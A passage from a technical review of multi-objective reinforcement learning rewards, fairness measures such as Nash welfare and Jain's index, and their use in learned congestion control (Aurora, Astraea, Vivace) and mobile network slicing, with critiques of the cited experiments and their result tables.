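Alpha-fairness acts like a weighted sum whose weights change with the outcome. A small increase in Vᵢ counts in proportion to Vᵢ^(−α). Under Nash welfare, where α = 1, the same small increase in throughput counts five times as much for a phone that averages 1 Mbps as for one that averages 5 Mbps.

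An ordinary reward that uses the final weights can fail to recover the policy they came from. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A controller makes one decision between two actions, with rewards of (1, 4) and (3, 1). To maximise Nash welfare, it should choose the first action with probability 7/12, which gives average returns of (1.83, 2.75). The corresponding weights are the reciprocals of these returns, about 0.545 and 0.364. With those weights fixed, both actions score 2.0, so every policy is optimal, including one that always picks the second action.

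Kim and colleagues also trained policies for a small grid world with three goals, each of which gives reward for a separate objective. The training data were 300 runs of a policy that moved at random.

| Policy | Sum of returns | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained on the sum | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Trained on Nash welfare | 0.082 | 0.996 |

Training on the sum made the returns less equal than they were under random movement, even though all three returns were in the reward. The policy favoured the nearest goal. Training on Nash welfare instead made the returns almost equal and reduced their total by about 5%. This loss depends on the task and would be larger if one goal were much harder to reach. The returns are averages, so a single run could still favour one goal.

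### What nonlinear objectives cost in training

Many reinforcement learning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and the value of everything after it. The split works for sums because past rewards add the same amount to every option, so they cannot change which is best. Hayes and colleagues point out that the split fails when utility is a nonlinear function of each episode's return.

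Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe a choice between one unit of reward for a first objective or for a second. Under maximin, the better choice may depend on how much reward each objective has already received. A controller that observes only current conditions cannot make that choice reliably, so it needs a record of past rewards.

If the utility applies to averages instead, the controller doesn't need that record but may have to randomise. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that with K objectives, the optimum is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies from the Pareto front. The result covers any utility that improves whenever one objective improves and the others stay the same. With two phones, two policies are enough, as in the coin toss.

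Nonlinearity also distorts the learning signal. Policy-gradient methods estimate how small changes to the policy affect the objective. For a utility f of average returns J₁, J₂ and so on, the gradient is

∇f(J) = (∂f/∂J₁)∇J₁ + (∂f/∂J₂)∇J₂ + …

The derivatives of f act as weights, and they depend on the true averages, which training can only estimate. Under Nash welfare, a phone with a true average of 2 Mbps should have a weight of 1/2. If the estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 3 Mbps, the average weight is (1 + 1/3)/2 = 0.67, which is a third too high even though the throughput estimate is right on average.

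*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) studies how much data it takes to control this bias. To find a policy within ε of the best, earlier policy-gradient methods needed a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, while ordinary reinforcement learning needs 1/ε². Halving the error therefore multiplied the data needed by 16 instead of four.

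Ganesh and Aggarwal start with an estimate from one run and add a random correction. With probability 1/2^q, their method samples 2^q runs, calculates the derivatives once from all the runs and once from the first half, and multiplies the difference by 2^q. On average, the corrected estimate equals the one from a very large batch, but the expected number of runs grows only with the logarithm of that batch's size. They prove that this brings the number of runs needed back to order 1/ε².

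For smooth enough utilities, they prove that the standard natural policy gradient method reaches the same rate without the correction. Alpha-fairness is smooth enough as long as every return stays above some positive minimum. The guarantee is weakest in networks where one user may get almost nothing, because that minimum is then close to zero, and these are the networks where fairness matters most.

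A controller trained on a weighted sum may miss an outcome that the sum could have selected, because the objectives can interfere with each other during training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) found that objectives pulled the policy in opposing directions in 36 to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks. Adding the objectives before each update cancelled 60 to 65% of the learning signal. The paper's method still uses linear weights, but it limits each objective's effect on the update separately before combining them. It found a wider range of good trade-offs than earlier methods.

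### Comparing scalarisation methods

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared linear scalarisation with Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point:

maxᵢ wᵢ|Vᵢ − zᵢ|,

where zᵢ is slightly better than the best value found for objective i. In the antenna example, with equal weights and an ideal point of (10, 10), the wide beam has a largest weighted shortfall of 3 and the other settings have 5. Chebyshev scalarisation therefore selects the wide beam.

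Shah and Jeewa trained a separate policy for each set of weights, using 11 sets for a task with two objectives and 64 for one with three. They averaged the results over ten random seeds. In the two-objective task, Deep Sea Treasure Concave, a submarine looks for treasure and receives a penalty for each step. More distant treasure is worth more. The task's Pareto front has ten points and bends inwards. They also tested Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once without weights.

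| Method | Front points found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

The linear method found only the two ends of the front, as expected from the geometry. Those two points still cover 97% of the hypervolume, the size of the region that the solutions dominate, so a study that reported only hypervolume would make it look as if the linear method had found nearly the whole front.

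Chebyshev's result is more surprising, since the formula should be able to select points where the front bends inwards. The Bellman problem may explain it. At each step, the method applies the formula to estimates of future returns, which leaves out the penalties the submarine has already incurred. Shah and Jeewa also saw both scalarised methods find solutions during training and later lose them.

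The second task, Four-Room, had three objectives and an unknown Pareto front. The linear method did better on it, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for the Chebyshev method. It also found more solutions, although the paper gives the counts as 14 and 11 in its text and as 12 and 9 in its results table. The task had too many state-action combinations for Pareto Q-learning. Neither task resembles a network, but the results show that a more expressive objective does not guarantee better training results.

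### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its abilities. It argues that one number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies that agents should learn from several rewards instead.

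They argue partly from the geometry above, where no weights favour outcomes on parts of the Pareto front that bend inwards. They also point to lexicographic preferences, in which any gain in one objective outweighs every possible gain in another. An operator might rank emergency calls above ordinary traffic this way, and in general no single utility number can represent such a ranking.

Vamplew and colleagues also make practical arguments for tracking objectives separately. An agent that does so can adapt quickly when priorities change, and people can ask which trade-off led to a bad decision. The group also thinks several rewards are usually easier to specify than one that captures everything.

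The argument from geometry applies to weighted sums, which are only one kind of single reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the conditions under which a single reward is enough. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything an agent has observed and done. Four standard axioms of decision theory guarantee that some utility function represents the preferences:

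- **Completeness:** any two options are comparable, though they may be equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

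The reward for each step can then be the change in utility the step causes, so the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Suppose the goal for each call is to maximise the smaller of the two phones' data totals. The reward is 1 for each megabit sent to the phone that is behind and 0 for any other megabit. This single reward expresses maximin for each call, but computing it requires a running total for each phone. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward based only on the latest observation and action requires a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over from one step to the next.

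Preferences about averages can violate independence. Suppose policies are judged by the smaller of the two phones' average throughputs. Always serving the first phone and always serving the second are then equally bad, and independence requires them to stay equal when each is mixed half and half with "always serve the first phone". But mixing "always serve the first phone" with itself still gives the second phone nothing, while mixing in "always serve the second phone" produces the coin toss, which gives both phones 5 Mbps on average. No single reward can represent this preference, even with a perfect memory.

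Goals with limits can cause the same problem. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one return while keeping another above a threshold can violate the independence and continuity axioms. The mobile slice's goal, to deliver 90% of packets on time with as little capacity as possible, has this form. The mathematics does not settle whether such goals are irrational or the axioms are too strict. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends staying open to other ways of describing goals.

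Skalse and Abate prove that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal only if that goal is equivalent to a weighted sum. Maximin meets this condition only if one objective is the lowest under every policy. They require the whole ranking to match because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

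Writing a reward is trivial if it only has to make a chosen policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a reward of +1 for the desired action and −1 for any other does this for any deterministic policy without memory. A designer could select the wide beam this way, but would have to know before training that it was the right choice.

Bowling and colleagues show that a suitable reward exists for any preference that satisfies the axioms, but not that a designer can easily write it down. The geometric argument from Vamplew and colleagues shows that weighted sums are too narrow, but it does not rule out single rewards that use memory. Aurora's reward is a fixed weighted sum of the latest interval's measurements, so the limit on weighted sums applies to it whichever side is right about rewards in general. A base station could keep the running totals that a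 maximin reward needs, but a sender could not do so without seeing other flows.

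## Fairness between flows in congestion control experiments

### Aurora on a shared link

Liao and colleagues ran several Aurora flows over one emulated link to test how they shared it. The link carried 80 Mbps with a 60-millisecond round trip, and its buffer held 4.8 megabytes, eight times the amount of data in transit at full speed. Aurora sent so aggressively that competing flows got almost nothing. They attribute this to the reward, which increases with throughput but does not account for steadiness or equal sharing.

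The test is consistent with that explanation but does not rule out others. Aurora was trained without competing flows, and this link was 13 times faster than the fastest one used in training. Speed alone is probably not the cause, since a lone Aurora flow performs well on links of up to 128 Mbps.

Hand-designed algorithms can share bandwidth just as badly. In another of the group's tests, one flow competed with a growing number of CUBIC flows on a 100 Mbps link. Aurora and BBR were the least fair, with 10 to 60 times the throughput of the average CUBIC flow. BBR, which Google designed by hand, sets its rate from estimates of the link's capacity and minimum delay. It has no reward or training, so an uneven split is not in itself evidence of a faulty reward.

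Mbrice and Liu got a much milder result in their student project. They wrote their own simulator, retrained Aurora with a single random seed and ran two copies of it against each other 50 times, with the second flow joining 50 intervals after the first. Jain's index averaged 0.901, or roughly a 2:1 split. The worst run scored 0.672, or about 85:15. The index was slightly lower, about 0.88, without the head start, although the head start was meant to make the competition harsher.

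Mbrice and Liu present this as a failure to reproduce the impossible index below 0.5 mentioned earlier. Liao and colleagues give no index for Aurora, which they left out of their main fairness comparison because they had already shown it to be unfair. Still, getting a third of the link is very different from getting almost nothing. Mbrice and Liu suggest that random loss of up to 5% in their training made the policy cautious, but Jay and colleagues trained the original Aurora with the same range of loss. Link speed is a more obvious difference. The two simulated flows shared about 3.5 Mbps, well within Aurora's training range. Neither study ran competing flows at both speeds.

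### What Aurora can observe

Aurora's inputs may affect fairness as much as its reward does. They are three statistics on latency and acknowledgements, none of which shows how fast Aurora is sending.

Two flows that pass through the same queue experience much the same latency and loss, whatever their rates. If both run Aurora's policy, they will take about the same action, which multiplies their current rates by about the same factor. Suppose one flow sends 200 packets per second and the other 100. If both slow down by 2.5%, they send 195 and 97.5, still a 2:1 split. The policy's inputs will not match exactly for the two flows. For example, a new flow that has never had an empty queue will compare current latency with a minimum that is too high. But the inputs don't indicate which flow is larger. Adding a fairness term to the reward would not fix this, because the policy would still lack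 the information it needed to act on the term.

One of Mbrice and Liu's modified versions is relevant to this idea. It kept Aurora's reward but added two inputs, an estimate of the number of competing flows and the flow's own share of the estimated capacity. Against an unmodified Aurora flow, this version scored 0.863, below the unmodified pair's 0.901. In a separate run in which flows came and went, it scored 0.92 to 0.95 when three or four flows were active, and the unmodified version scored 0.91 to 0.92. These differences are too small to be conclusive. The unmodified pair's score rose from 0.901 in the first test to 0.99 in the two-flow part of the second, a larger difference than those between the versions within each test.

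### How Astraea changed the training

Liao and colleagues built a controller called Astraea that differs from Aurora in its inputs, training and reward. Its inputs include the flow's highest throughput so far and its current throughput as a fraction of that, so it can work out its own rate. Each training episode puts two to five flows on an emulated link of 40 to 160 Mbps, with different round-trip times. All the flows use the same policy, and all receive the same reward:

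R = 0.1T − 0.02D − L − 0.02F − 0.01V

T is the total throughput of all flows as a fraction of the link's capacity. D measures latency above a tolerated level, L measures loss, and V measures how much each flow's throughput fluctuates over time. F, the fairness term, is the standard deviation of the flows' throughputs divided by their total.

Liao and colleagues chose F over Jain's index because the index barely changes when shares are nearly equal. If the gap between two flows is a fraction d of their total, Jain's index is 1/(1 + d²), whereas F is d/2, so F remains equally sensitive to changes in the gap as the shares approach equality. Going from an equal split to 60:40 lowers the index by only 0.038 but raises F from 0 to 0.1. (Liao and colleagues give 0.19 rather than 0.1, which is close to what their formula would give if it divided by the mean instead of the total.)

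The weight on F is small. When one of two flows takes everything, F is 0.5 and the reward falls by 0.01, the same as for leaving 10% of the link idle. But T counts total throughput, so it doesn't change when capacity moves from one flow to another. Sharing is therefore close to what the earlier discussion called an indifferent metric, and even a small weight can decide how such a metric turns out. Aurora's reward counts only its own throughput, so that reward rises when it takes capacity from another flow. Giving all the flows one reward may have mattered as much as adding F.

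Training uses two neural networks. The actor sets how much unacknowledged data a flow may have in transit, using only that flow's measurements. The critic predicts future reward from those measurements plus the largest and smallest throughputs on the link, the number of flows, and the link's capacity, delay and buffer size. Its predictions guide changes to the actor. The reward depends on what every flow does, so a critic given only one flow's measurements would receive a very noisy signal. A deployed sender runs the actor alone and needs no information about other flows.

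In the main test, three Astraea flows joined a 100 Mbps link at 40-second intervals. Jain's index averaged 0.991, and flows took an average of 0.4 seconds to come within 10% of their fair share. The index stayed above 0.95 on links of 20 to 200 Mbps with two to eight flows and round trips of up to 200 milliseconds, including some settings outside the training range. Equal sharing did not seem to reduce throughput much. A single Astraea flow averaged 732 Mbps between continents, compared with 236 Mbps for Orca, which combines CUBIC with a learned component.

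### Fairness term or multi-flow training

Liao and colleagues did not run an ablation that separates the effect of the fairness term from that of multi-flow training. They varied the weight on F from 0.05 to 0.35 and found that Jain's index stayed high, but they did not try zero. The weight they list for training, 0.02, is outside this range. Jain's index could have stayed high because a small weight is enough or because the term is unnecessary.

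The missing experiment would train several flows together with the same shared reward but no weight on F. Training one flow alone with F in the reward would be uninformative, because F is always zero for a lone flow. Another useful experiment would keep the multi-flow training but reward each flow for its own throughput, which Jay and colleagues suspected could make Aurora more aggressive.

*Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* comes close to that last experiment. It applied Aurora's training algorithm and type of reward to two competing flows in a data-centre simulator, and the flows never settled into a stable division of the link. The reward may not be the cause, because the same standard algorithm, PPO, also failed to learn with the paper's own reward, which favours equal sharing. The paper attributes the failures to each flow's limited view of the network and to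 the changing behaviour of the other learners. Training succeeded only with the paper's new algorithm, which was not tested with Aurora's reward.

### A penalty that did not measure sharing

Mbrice and Liu tried a lighter fix, adding a term to Aurora's reward that penalizes taking more than a fair share. They trained one policy for each penalty weight λ and ran each one against an unmodified Aurora flow.

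| Penalty weight λ | Jain's index | Modified flow (Mbps) | Unmodified flow (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Their summary credits a modest penalty with the best fairness, which is true only among the modified versions. None of these, including those with extra inputs or a heavier weight on loss, beat the fairness index of 0.901 for two unmodified flows. At the best penalty weight, the index was 0.876, and the flow that was supposed to hold back still got 2.3 Mbps while its competitor got 1.3 Mbps. The index varied enough between runs that the difference from 0.901 could be due to chance, so the penalty may have had no effect at that weight.

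The definition of the penalty may explain why. It is

λ × max(0, x − Ĉ/N),

where x is the flow's throughput, N is the number of flows and Ĉ is an estimate of the link's capacity. The estimate multiplies the flow's own sending rate by the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. When few packets are lost, that is simply the flow's own rate. With two flows, the penalty then comes to λ/2 for each unit of throughput, whether the flow has a tenth of the link or nine tenths. If it uses the same units as the rest of the reward, a λ of 2 merely lowers the weight on throughput from 10 to 9, and a λ of 5 lowers it to 7.5.

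Mbrice and Liu suggest that the policy trained with λ = 5 learned to take capacity before the second flow arrived and then keep it. They did not test this, and they trained only once for each weight, so an unlucky seed could explain the result. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a penalty based on the flow's actual share would work.

### Harm to existing traffic

Mbrice and Liu's unmodified Aurora got 3.03 Mbps while a competing CUBIC flow got 0.32 Mbps, a ratio of 9.5. With a penalty weight of 2, the ratio rose to 13. Neither ratio shows how much Aurora reduced CUBIC's throughput, because CUBIC might have performed poorly on those links even without Aurora.

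*Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* (Ware, Mukerjee et al., 2019) proposes measuring harm by comparing a flow's performance with and without a competing flow. If a flow achieves x alone and y in competition, the harm is (x − y)/x for metrics where more is better, such as throughput, and (y − x)/y for metrics where less is better, such as latency. A video call that drops from 15 to 10 Mbps when a file transfer starts suffers a throughput harm of 0.33. If its latency rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds, the latency harm is 0.2.

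Jain's index also doesn't show which algorithm harms the other. It gives a 90:10 split the same score whichever algorithm gets 90% of the bandwidth, but users of the established algorithm have reason to complain only if the new one does.

The average harm to CUBIC in Mbrice and Liu's test was only 0.243. If CUBIC could normally have filled the link alone, a drop to a tenth of the total throughput would have meant a harm of about 0.9. In most runs, therefore, CUBIC must have used little of the link even when it was alone. This is probably because CUBIC slows down whenever it loses packets, and the simulated links can lose up to 5% of packets at random.

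The results from Liao and colleagues suggest more serious damage. CUBIC used most of their 100 Mbps link when no Aurora flow was competing with it. If Aurora gets at least ten times the throughput of a single CUBIC flow on that link, CUBIC is left with at most about 9 Mbps, a harm of roughly 0.9.

Ware and colleagues suggest accepting a new algorithm if it harms an established one no more than the established one harms itself. Two CUBIC flows that share a link equally each lose half of what they would get alone, so the limit on that link would be about 0.5, and Aurora would exceed it. The limit would be much lower in Mbrice and Liu's simulator, because two flows that each use little of a link hardly affect each other. Mbrice and Liu did not run CUBIC against CUBIC, so it is unclear whether a harm of 0.243 would be within the limit.

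Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022), in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric*, object that calculating harm takes more experimental data than calculating fairness, and that nobody had yet tested its practical benefits. Ware, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions*, reduce the number of experiments needed by using a genetic algorithm to search for network conditions in which different congestion control algorithms interact badly. With 300 experiments, the search found harm about as high as a sweep of 3,500 did.

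### Equal shares without a fairness term

A reward can produce equal shares even if it has no term for them. *PCC* (2014) introduced senders that repeatedly try slightly different rates and move towards whichever gives the higher utility, a score calculated from local measurements. Each sender maximizes only its own utility and has no information about the others. With a suitable utility function, however, they all stop adjusting only when their shares are equal.

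Dong, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *PCC Vivace*, extended this approach. Unlike Aurora, Vivace does not train a neural network in advance. It tests rates 5% above and below its current one, estimates the slope of the utility and adjusts the rate accordingly. Its utility is

u = x^0.9 − 900xg − 11.35xL,

where x is the sending rate in Mbps, g is how fast the round-trip time is rising and L is the fraction of packets lost. Dong and colleagues prove that any number of senders with this kind of utility will converge to equal rates on a shared bottleneck that forwards packets in order of arrival.

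The version without the latency term shows why. Suppose the senders overload a link of capacity C. If S is their total rate, the link loses a fraction L = 1 − C/S of packets. A sender has no reason to change its rate when the benefit of sending slightly more equals the cost:

0.9x^(−0.1) = 11.35(L + xC/S²).

L, C and S are the same for every sender. As x increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so only one value of x satisfies the equation, and every sender must have that rate. The equal rates depend on multiplying the loss penalty by x, so that a large flow is penalized more than a small one for the same increase in congestion. Aurora's penalties for latency and loss do not depend on the sender's rate in this way.

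If the link is exactly full, with no loss yet, the 5% tests bring the senders' rates closer together. Suppose two senders use 90 and 10 Mbps of a 100 Mbps link, and each tests new rates while the other's rate stays fixed. The larger sender's utility would be about 14 at 94.5 Mbps and 55 at 85.5, so it slows down. The smaller one's would be 7.7 at 10.5 Mbps and 7.6 at 9.5, so it speeds up. The senders in *PCC* change their rates by percentages, as Aurora does, but they can still reach equal shares because large and small senders make different decisions.

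The result also depends on every sender using the same utility function. For a related loss-based utility, Dong and colleagues show that senders settle at chosen rates if each sender's loss penalty equals the link's capacity divided by that sender's intended rate. Two senders would split a 100 Mbps link into 75 and 25 Mbps with penalties of 1.33 and 4. The loss penalties therefore determine how flows share the link, even though the utility has no sharing term. A sender could take a larger share by lowering its own penalty.

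Equal sharing can also be wasteful. *PCC* began with a simpler utility, throughput minus the sending rate times the loss rate. With many competing senders, that utility would give each an equal share of a link that loses almost half of its packets. Vivace's settings are meant to tolerate up to 5% random loss, and its theory implies that congestion loss can approach the same level when many senders compete.

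The proof also doesn't ensure that flows reach equal shares soon enough to benefit. Liao and colleagues started three Vivace flows at 40-second intervals on a 100 Mbps link with a 120-millisecond round trip. The flows barely reached equal shares before they ended. Larger rate adjustments fixed this but made Vivace unstable when the round trip was 12 milliseconds.

### When flows see different delays

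The data-centre controller in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* relies on a similar fixed point, a combination of rates at which no flow has reason to change. Its reward is

r = −(target − I√x)²,

where x is the flow's rate and I is its latency inflation, the current round-trip time divided by the round-trip time in an empty network. If I√x is above the target, the flow should slow down, which also shortens the queue. If it is below, the flow should speed up. The flows can come to rest below the target only if they are all already sending at full speed. Otherwise each flow ends up with x = (target/I)², so flows with the same inflation have the same rate.

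The equal-inflation assumption matters because the formula squares the ratio between flows' inflation, so a flow with 25% higher inflation than another gets a 36% lower rate. The paper argues that flows through the same congested switch see about the same inflation because packets spend far longer in the queue than on the rest of the trip.

That argument is incomplete, because inflation is a flow's round-trip time divided by its empty-network time. If a queue adds 20 microseconds to round trips that would otherwise take 5 and 10 microseconds, the two flows have inflations of 5 and 3, and the flow with the longer path gets (5/3)² ≈ 2.8 times the rate of the other. A longer queue would make the difference larger. The assumption holds only if the flows have similar empty-network times as well as a shared queue, which is more plausible inside a data centre than on the Internet.

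In simulation, the trained controller shared bandwidth less evenly as the number of flows grew. It was trained with two, four and eight flows and tested with up to 8,192.

| Competing flows | Slowest rate as a share of the fastest | Link capacity used |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 95% | 92% |
| 1,024 | 70% | 90% |
| 4,096 | 44% | 91% |
| 8,192 | 29% | 92% |

Part of the decline may come from the measure, because the highest and lowest values among thousands of flows tend to be further apart than among a hundred. But DCQCN, a hand-designed algorithm, kept the ratio at 64% with 8,192 flows. The theorem describes where perfectly adjusted flows would settle, but it does not guarantee that a trained policy will get them there.

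Differences in delay are a general problem for congestion control. In *Making Congestion Control Algorithms Insensitive to Underlying Propagation Delays*, Illick, Roger and colleagues describe the time signals take to cross the network as fundamental to how competing flows divide bandwidth. Astraea was trained with mixed round-trip times, but when Liao and colleagues put five of its flows on one link with round trips of 40 to 200 milliseconds, they still shared bandwidth somewhat unevenly. Flows with shorter round trips got more, probably because they received feedback sooner.

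*Contracts*, by Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, offers a way to compare these designs. Senders cannot see the link's capacity or one another, so they must infer their fair shares from signals they can observe. The fair share is proportional to 1/√(loss rate) in Reno, an older version of TCP, and to 1/I² in the data-centre reward. Flows end up with equal rates if they all apply the same rule to the same signal.

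Astraea seems to have learned a rule of this kind. Liao and colleagues found that, under its learned policy, flows with lower throughput tolerate more delay before they slow down. When two flows share a queue, there is a range of delays at which the larger one slows down while the smaller one speeds up. (One sentence in their analysis reverses this relation, but the reversed rule would widen the gap between the flows.) The fairness term may have steered training towards this rule. Vivace and the data-centre controller show that a reward without such a term can also favour equal shares, as long as it makes large flows respond more strongly to congestion.

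### Flows with different needs

Equal throughput is not always the right goal. *Hercules* (2024) notes that fairness is harder to define when flows have different requirements. A file transfer can use as much capacity as it gets, while a voice call needs little throughput but low delay.

Xing and Shahzad (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Application-Specific TCP Congestion-Control*, let each application choose what its own traffic should optimise. A central server trains the controllers and can see every application's throughput. It calculates

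S = α × min(G − gap, 0) + (1 − α) × improvement,

where the gap is the largest difference between this application's throughput and any other's, G is the difference the network manager will tolerate, and the improvement is how much the chosen objective has risen above its recent average, ignoring small fluctuations. The reward is 1 if S is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The fairness part has no effect until the gap exceeds G. Because the reward keeps only the sign of S, it can be the same for a slightly unfair split and a severely unfair one.

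Xing and Shahzad tested the system on three simulated network layouts with 2 Mbps bottlenecks. Jain's fairness index was 0.88 to 0.95 when applications maximised throughput, 0.92 to 0.95 when they minimised jitter (variation in delay) and about 0.998 when they minimised latency. We would expect this pattern if sharing competes with throughput but not with low latency. An application can raise its throughput by taking more than its share of bandwidth, but doing so is less useful when the goal is short queues.

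They credit the fairness part of the reward with the high scores, but they did not run the system with α at zero, so the near-perfect latency score might not have needed a fairness term. In each fairness test, all the applications had the same objective, so the results do not show how a file transfer would share a link with a voice call, the kind of mixture the system is meant to handle.

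## Delay tails and load balance in mobile network experiments

A sender on the Internet can only estimate how other flows are performing, but a mobile network can log the throughput of every phone it serves. Some test set-ups also report the delay of every packet. Researchers can therefore add terms for equal sharing or slow packets to a reward and compare the results with and without them.

### Blocks, slices and schedulers

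A base station divides its radio capacity by time and frequency into resource blocks. In LTE, the 4G standard, a block is 180 kHz wide and lasts half a millisecond. How much data a block carries depends on the phone's signal strength. A slice controller decides how many blocks an operator or service gets, and a faster program, the scheduler, assigns those blocks to individual phones.

Slicing experiments often use three kinds of slice. A broadband slice carries traffic such as video, a low-latency slice carries urgent traffic such as messages to self-driving cars, and a sensor slice serves many small devices that send or receive little data.

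### Rewarding the mean or the deadline

In the slicing study by Tehrani and Alsoliman, the controller adds or removes blocks once a second, and the scheduler assigns them every millisecond. The goal is to deliver 90% of packets within 5 milliseconds, using as few blocks as possible, while traffic rises and falls. The controller's inputs include the mean delay, its standard deviation and the share of packets that arrived in time.

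The study compared two trained controllers with three simpler policies.

| Policy | Average blocks | Packets within 5 ms | Mean delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the share of packets in time | 56.2 | 89% | 3.01 |
| Trained on mean delay | 54.8 | 75% | 4.86 |
| Simple rule | 54.7 | 78% | 4.47 |
| Fixed, sized for average traffic | 60 | 72% | 6.03 |
| Fixed, sized for peak traffic | 120 | 100% | 1.11 |

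The simple rule adds blocks when fewer than 90% of packets arrive in time and removes them otherwise. It involves no learning, but it delivered slightly more packets in time than the controller trained on mean delay.

Both trained controllers faced the same simulated traffic, and the paper describes only one learning method and one set of inputs for its simulations, so the reward is the main difference between them. But the mean-delay reward peaked at a mean of 5 milliseconds, a much looser target than the other reward's 90% of packets within 5 milliseconds. In the textbook queue described earlier, where delays follow an exponential distribution, a mean of 5 milliseconds puts only 63% of packets within that limit. Reaching 90% requires a mean of about 2.2 milliseconds.

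The lower mean could account for most of the improvement. In the same textbook queue, cutting the mean from 4.86 to 3.01 milliseconds raises the share of packets that arrive in time from 64% to 81%, a gain of 17 percentage points, compared with 14 in the experiment. The simulated delays do not follow the textbook distribution exactly, but the similar gains suggest that a mean-delay controller with a target of about 3 milliseconds, which Tehrani and Alsoliman did not train, might have done nearly as well.

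The mean-delay controller delivered slightly more packets in time than the fixed allocation of 60 blocks and used fewer blocks, so the comparison also does not show that training on the mean made slow packets worse. The controller's reward seems to have improved the tail, but by less than the slice needed. The results are single figures without error bars and omit the 95th and 99th percentiles of delay.

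Tehrani and Alsoliman also trained a percentile-based controller on Colosseum, a large emulator that passes real radio signals through simulated surroundings. The controller learned to meet its target of delivering 80% of packets on time. They did not run a mean-delay controller there, so the test shows that the percentile reward can work with real radio equipment, but not that it works better than a mean-delay reward.

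### The unlearnable region

Rewarding the share of packets in time creates a problem of its own. Tehrani and Alsoliman start from a reward that pays λε for each packet in time and charges λ(1 − ε) for each late one. Here ε is the share of packets that may be late, and λ sets how much punctuality matters compared with saving blocks. They divide the total by the average number of packets and subtract N, the number of blocks used. With many packets, the average reward is approximately

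λ(P − (1 − ε)) − N,

where P is the share of packets in time. For a fixed λ, this is a weighted sum of punctuality and cost. The 90% target only subtracts a constant, so it has no effect on which policy is best. The designer has to find a λ for which the best policy happens to meet the target.

Below a certain number of blocks, no packet meets the deadline. Adding a few blocks shortens every delay but leaves P at zero, so the reward changes only by the penalty for the extra blocks. Suppose that λ is 200, that no packet arrives in time with fewer than 40 blocks, and that 90% do with 55.

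| Blocks | Packets in time | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −180 |
| 20 | 0% | −200 |
| 30 | 0% | −210 |
| 55 | 90% | −55 |

Using 55 blocks is by far the best of these options. But a controller that starts at 30 and makes small changes gets a higher reward with each block it gives up, until it requests none and the slice delivers nothing. Tehrani and Alsoliman call this range the "unlearnable region". A larger λ would not help, because it multiplies a share that is not changing.

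Training can therefore produce a policy that performs poorly on a metric that is in the reward. Users would see much the same result as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, where an omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. But the harmful state in the theorem maximizes the proxy, whereas in the slicing example a good policy maximizes the reward and training moves away from it.

Tehrani and Alsoliman infer the problem from the shape of the reward and do not report training runs that failed this way. Whether a controller gets stuck would also depend on how widely it explores. Their controller can add 32 blocks in one action, so in the example it could jump from 30 blocks to 62 and learn that packets then start to arrive in time.

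Their remedy is to pay the controller for requesting more blocks when punctuality is far below the target, and to reduce the payment as punctuality improves. In the case they plot, the new reward still peaks at the same 55 blocks as the old one. (The printed formula would also pay for extra blocks after every packet is already in time, so it probably contains a sign error.)

This change makes the main comparison harder to interpret, because the percentile-based controller had a reward designed to make learning easier, while the paper gives no formula for the mean-delay reward. As a training signal, mean delay does have the advantage of falling with every added block, even when all packets are late.

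### Smoother scores and clipped scores

A designer can avoid a completely flat reward by replacing the yes-or-no deadline with a smooth curve. Wu, Farooq and colleagues (2026), in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback*, do this for networks built to O-RAN, a set of open standards for mobile base stations. Each user's score is

F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b))),

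where x is the deadline minus the user's latency. The reward also includes a penalty for using resources. F always has some slope, so a late user still scores higher when latency falls.

The curve's steepness has to suit the deadline. Wu and colleagues list a = 20 and b = 0.0005, with deadlines of 0.001 seconds for low-latency users and 0.1 seconds for broadband users. If latency is in seconds, a low-latency user scores 0.4975 at the deadline and 0.4925 at twice the deadline. The curve is almost straight over that range, so a low-latency user's average score depends almost entirely on mean latency. A steeper curve would separate users who meet the deadline from those who miss it more clearly, but it would also flatten out sooner for users far past the deadline.

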